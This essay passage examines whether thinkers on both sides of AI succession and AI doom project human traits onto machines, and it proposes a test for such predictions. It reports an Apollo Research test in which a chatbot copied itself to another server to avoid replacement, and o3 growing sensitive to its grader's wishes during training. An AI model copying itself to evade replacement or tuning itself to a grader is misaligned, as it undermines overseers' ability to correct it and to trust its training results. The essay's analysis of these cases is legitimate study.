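Kulveit replied that he has somewhat overlapping concerns about the spread of beliefs in AI doom. He defended his focus on psychology by arguing that ethics and long-range forecasting are so hard that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position, and so tend to settle on whatever fits what they already believe. His argument is a good reason to be suspicious of the claim that succession would be good, but a weaker one for doubting that machines will be curious, because that is partly an engineering question and experiments can expose wishful thinking about it.

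### How successionists can answer

Schmidhuber can reply that he has built small curious machines, not just imagined them. His algorithm rewards a program for learning, and a programmer who found science dull could run it and get the same behaviour. He took the idea from watching babies, but copying one human trait on purpose isn't projection, because it doesn't require assuming that the machine has other human traits.

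This is a good defence of the claim that people can build curious machines. But Schmidhuber predicts much more, including that AIs that aren't free to set their own goals will never be as smart as those that are. He may be right, but he may also be repeating Kasparov's mistake of assuming that a machine can reach the highest level only by working the way he does.

His algorithm also doesn't support his prediction that AI scientists will be fascinated by their origins in human civilisation, since an agent running it would drop the subject once it could learn more elsewhere. When he said they would be interested "just like human scientists", he was arguing only from resemblance.

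Sutton turns the charge back on the critics. Rifat reports that he called it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones, and told a Toronto audience in 2023 that people needn't presume it would be catastrophic to let AIs set their own goals. On this view, the critics are the human-centred ones, because they judge every possible future by what humans want.

He does notice the same tendency in himself. He told Patel that his pride in AI as a triumph of human self-understanding was "all human-centric", and then tried to take the point of view of the universe instead. He still ranked designed beings above those that merely replicate, as one might expect of a computer scientist. A botanist might have chosen different events, such as the appearance of the first flowers, for the universe's four great stages.

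Sutton's reply also concerns whether human goals are the best ones, which is a question of values, and so doesn't address the prediction that machines will be curious. Someone could agree that humans have no special claim on the future and still doubt that a superintelligence would care about galaxies it couldn't use. If anything, expecting it to share a human love of discovery is more human-centred than doubting that it would.

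In Toronto, Sutton also argued that AIs could live peacefully with humans despite having different goals, because humans with different goals manage to live with each other. This argument also relies on AIs resembling humans. People get along partly because they have similar needs and no single person is strong enough to defeat everyone else. A superintelligence might not share those needs, and it might be strong enough to defeat everyone else.

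BetaKit reported that Sutton has also objected to regulation based on fear. Fear may well explain some of the support for regulation, but that doesn't refute the arguments for it, just as Kulveit's theory doesn't refute successionism.

### Whether the critics are projecting too

People who fear AI may be attributing human ambition to machines instead of human curiosity. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) gives the example of a July 2025 lecture in which Geoffrey Hinton described a chatbot that learned it would be replaced and copied itself to another server. "They want to survive like we do," he concluded. According to the essay, transcripts from Apollo Research show that the researchers had told the chatbot to achieve its goal at all cost and said that "nothing else matters". They had also given it a company email that explained how it might copy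 itself.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that people base their AI fantasies on something they already know. She credits the idea to the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who said that a big corporation is the kind of entity that pursues a single goal whatever the damage.

Hinton's phrase "like we do" certainly sounds like projection, but the argument he gave when asked about it doesn't depend on any likeness to humans. He said that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Mitchell replied that humans don't work that way, since someone who goes to fetch a cup of coffee doesn't first try to accumulate all the world's resources. But this reply uses humans as the model for machines, which is the habit the essay criticises. People who fetch coffee also have plenty of other concerns, and they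 couldn't seize the world's resources if they tried.

The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo told the magazine that a machine would care about its survival only if it had something like a living body that it had to keep working to maintain. He used to ask his students whether they really wanted an autonomous robot, because they probably couldn't send it to Mars. It would say, "That's too risky for me. You go." If he is right, machines with real concerns of their own might be reluctant explorers, which would be a problem for successionists. But Di Paolo models such machines on living things, and many living things explore despite the danger.

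The essay, from April 2026, concludes that today's AI systems show no evidence of having developed goals of their own. That now looks too confident, because later experiments with o3 by Højmark and colleagues showed the model becoming more sensitive to its grader's supposed wishes during training. No one had asked for this sensitivity in the prompt, though it isn't a will to survive.

Yudkowsky and Soares say they reject both humanlike and stereotypically machinelike pictures of AI, "even when the argument is 'for our side.'" For example, they don't accept that AIs will turn on humanity out of resentment at unpaid work, because a machine can be highly intelligent without whatever produces resentment in human brains. They also don't accept that an AI will wipe out humanity by blindly carrying on with a task, like a runaway lawnmower. They think a capable AI would know exactly what its operators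 had meant, but they worry that it wouldn't care.

They also deny that they imagine AI as cold. *Won't AIs inevitably be cold and logical* says that an AI's thinking needn't resemble a computer any more than a person's thinking resembles biochemistry. It adds that an AI without a sense of humour might have some strange counterpart to it that no human would recognise.

*Will AIs have human-like emotions?* recommends asking what behaviour an AI would need to succeed. A person playing a strong chess program can best predict its next move by asking which move is most likely to win. This is good advice for chess, where everyone knows what winning means. To apply it to a superintelligence, one has to know the machine's goal or show that the same behaviour would help with nearly any goal. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a review of a book by the same writers, raises the more basic question of whether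 people should reason about AI as though it had preferences at all.

### A test for projection

Since each side can accuse the other, it would help to have a test that doesn't depend on guessing at people's psychology. Three questions can be put to any prediction about what machines will want:

- Does it come from a stated mechanism?
- Would it change if the person making it had other tastes?
- What observation would count against it?

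A prediction that does badly may still turn out to be true, but then its author was lucky.

| Prediction | Mechanism | Would other tastes change it? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec: machines will share our values | Teaching, which could pass on any values | Probably | Machines that learn our culture but not our motives |
| Sutton: AIs or augmented humans will take over | Four premises about knowledge and power | No | A lasting worldwide halt to AI |
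| Schmidhuber: AIs that set their own goals will be the smartest | A reward for learning | Perhaps | The smartest AIs having no such drive |
| Schmidhuber: AIs will be fascinated by their origins | None | Probably | Curious AIs that ignore human history |
| Yudkowsky and Soares: a superintelligence won't care about human-style curiosity | Calculation does the same work | Probably not | A superintelligence that is curious much as people are |

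Moravec's explanation of why machines will go into space stands up well to the charge of projection, because it relies on corporate taxes and not on something he loves. His claim that machines will share our values is weaker, because if he had loved gardening above all else, he could have used the same argument to predict that robots would garden.

Sutton mostly escapes the charge, because he recommends rewarding machines for understanding and doesn't predict that they will value it. His forecast of succession has a different weakness, which is that it sets no time limit. He told Patel that the most intelligent things will gain power "over time", so he could still say that succession was coming even if the world stopped developing AI for fifty years.

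Schmidhuber's claim about which AIs will be the smartest is the easiest to check, and recent evidence weighs slightly against it. GPT-6 Astra explored the ARC-AGI-3 games more efficiently than the median person, and as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, it had no built-in drive to set its own goals. Schmidhuber could reply that these are small games with a definite end, and that machines will need such a drive when they turn to problems nobody has set them.

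Yudkowsky and Soares don't seem to be projecting their own tastes onto machines, because they predict an outcome they would hate. They expect a sense of humour to disappear from the universe if humanity hands power to AIs with very different goals, and they write that this would be tragic. As Cowen suggested, people can also be attracted to frightening conclusions, but that is different from projecting themselves onto machines.

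They have more trouble saying what would prove them wrong. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticizes them for not presenting a theory that data could falsify. Kulveit quotes its three writers as an example of people who treat AI progress as inevitable, but that doesn't make their criticism wrong. One commenter replied that Yudkowsky had long ago anticipated people who insist that only empirical evidence counts. It would be unreasonable to demand observations of a superintelligence before anyone has built one.

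But the prediction about curiosity is also loosely worded. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that AIs may end up with messy drives of their own, so the two could count a machine that loved discovery as a success for their theory, as long as its curiosity differed from ours in some way. To make a riskier prediction, they would have to say how closely a machine's curiosity must resemble ours before they admitted a mistake. Experimenters could help by running the sealed-room game with people as well as models. If the most capable models gave up about as much as people did for a useless pattern, lost interest in the same places, and kept doing so as they got better at planning, Yudkowsky and Soares would need to explain the resemblance.
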